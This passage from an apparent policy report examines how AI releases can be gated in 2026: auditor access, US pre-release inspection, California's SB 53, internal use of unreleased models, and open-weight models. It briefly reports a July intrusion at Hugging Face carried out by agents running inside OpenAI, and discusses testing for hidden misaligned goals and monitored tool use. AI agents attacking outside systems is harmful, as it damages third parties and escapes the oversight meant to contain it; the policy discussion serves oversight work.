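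Auditors also have to be able to publish enough to convince competitors. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could have helped other developers. Those same developers would need it before agreeing to slow down. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its systems. If each developer admitted the same evaluators, competitors could rely on their judgement without seeing each other's secrets.

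### Inspection before release

Governments can restrict model releases even when developers would not agree to it. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result resembles one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The wider launch followed on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

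These cases show that the US government can stop or delay a release by an American company, even under an officially voluntary framework. But access alone only lets officials inspect a model. To hold back its release until oversight is ready, they would have to specify which safeguards must work and refuse the release until they do. Thirty days may be enough to find a fault in a model, but building a shared identity system or a common log would take much longer.

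California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives their promises legal force. However, each developer writes its own framework and can change it, provided the developer publishes the new version and explains the change. A developer can therefore withdraw a promise openly more easily than it can break one quietly. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they do not need the state's permission to release it.

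SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. On a literal reading, some highly capable models may therefore fall outside the law's duties for frontier models. Kaplan's statement did not cover every model, so Anthropic's most powerful ones may still exceed the threshold.

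### Models that never leave the company

A check at public release comes too late if the developer is already using the model. Staff can give a new model access to internal code and research systems months before customers can use it, often with fewer restrictions. The July intrusion at Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, and most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. Cancelling a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not by itself stop staff from using the model.

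Strict checks before release could even increase internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers already have reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that automates AI research can help its owner get further ahead, and competitors can't learn from a model they never see. A long inspection before release would give developers another reason to delay it.

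New laws may not always be necessary. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most, regulators could interpret "deploy" to cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. There is precedent in the rules for other dangerous products, which restrict who inside an organisation may handle biological agents and new chemicals.

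Stix and colleagues propose that developers test a model for hidden misaligned goals and put controls in place before letting staff use it. Access would then depend on each person's need for the model. One internal team would supervise its use, and a separate board would oversee decisions about deployment. Since July, OpenAI has had a narrower rule of this kind, which allows its most powerful models to use tools only under monitoring.

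SB 53 covers internal use to some extent, since developers have to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of models and send the state summaries every three months. But Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* notes that public documents do not say who at each company is responsible for this. A quarterly summary could also have arrived after the damage at OpenAI, where about six weeks passed between the first warning and the intrusion. Such reports can help officials decide on later rules, but holding back internal use requires stopping staff before they start the agents.

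### What open-weight models change

Some gates depend more than others on controlling the model. The table shows what happens to each gate when people can download a capable model and run it themselves.

| Gate | Who can enforce it | Who is outside it | Effect of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or staged permissions | Whoever runs the market, network or payment system | Agents that act elsewhere | Small, because the system can block an action whatever model is behind it |
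| Company safety framework | The developer | Every other developer | The developer loses control once it publishes the model |
| Shared training limit | Auditors, if developers let them in | Developers that do not join | Others can continue training a published model |
| US access before release | The US government | Most foreign developers, and models used only internally | Release is the last chance to stop the model spreading |
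| California's SB 53 | The state, through fines | Smaller developers and models below the threshold | Most people who download a model have no duties under the law |

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months. A gate that binds only closed models may therefore delay a capability's spread by at most a year. If the safeguard takes 24 months to build, work on it would have to start at least 12 months before the first closed model reached the gate.

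Monitoring large computing centres may not close this gap. backslashN points out that some plans for international agreements assume that training a dangerous model would take so much computing power that inspectors would notice. Anthropic's figures weaken that assumption because they show that developers can train highly capable models with less computing power than outsiders had thought.

A ban on publishing such models also has little support among developers. Willison (2026) describes a July letter defending open models. Anthropic did not sign it and warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

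Restrictions at the places where agents act are therefore likely to last longer than restrictions on the models themselves. A payment network could refuse agents without a verified owner, regardless of which model they used or where it was trained. But it would first need a trusted way to verify owners, which the open internet still lacks.
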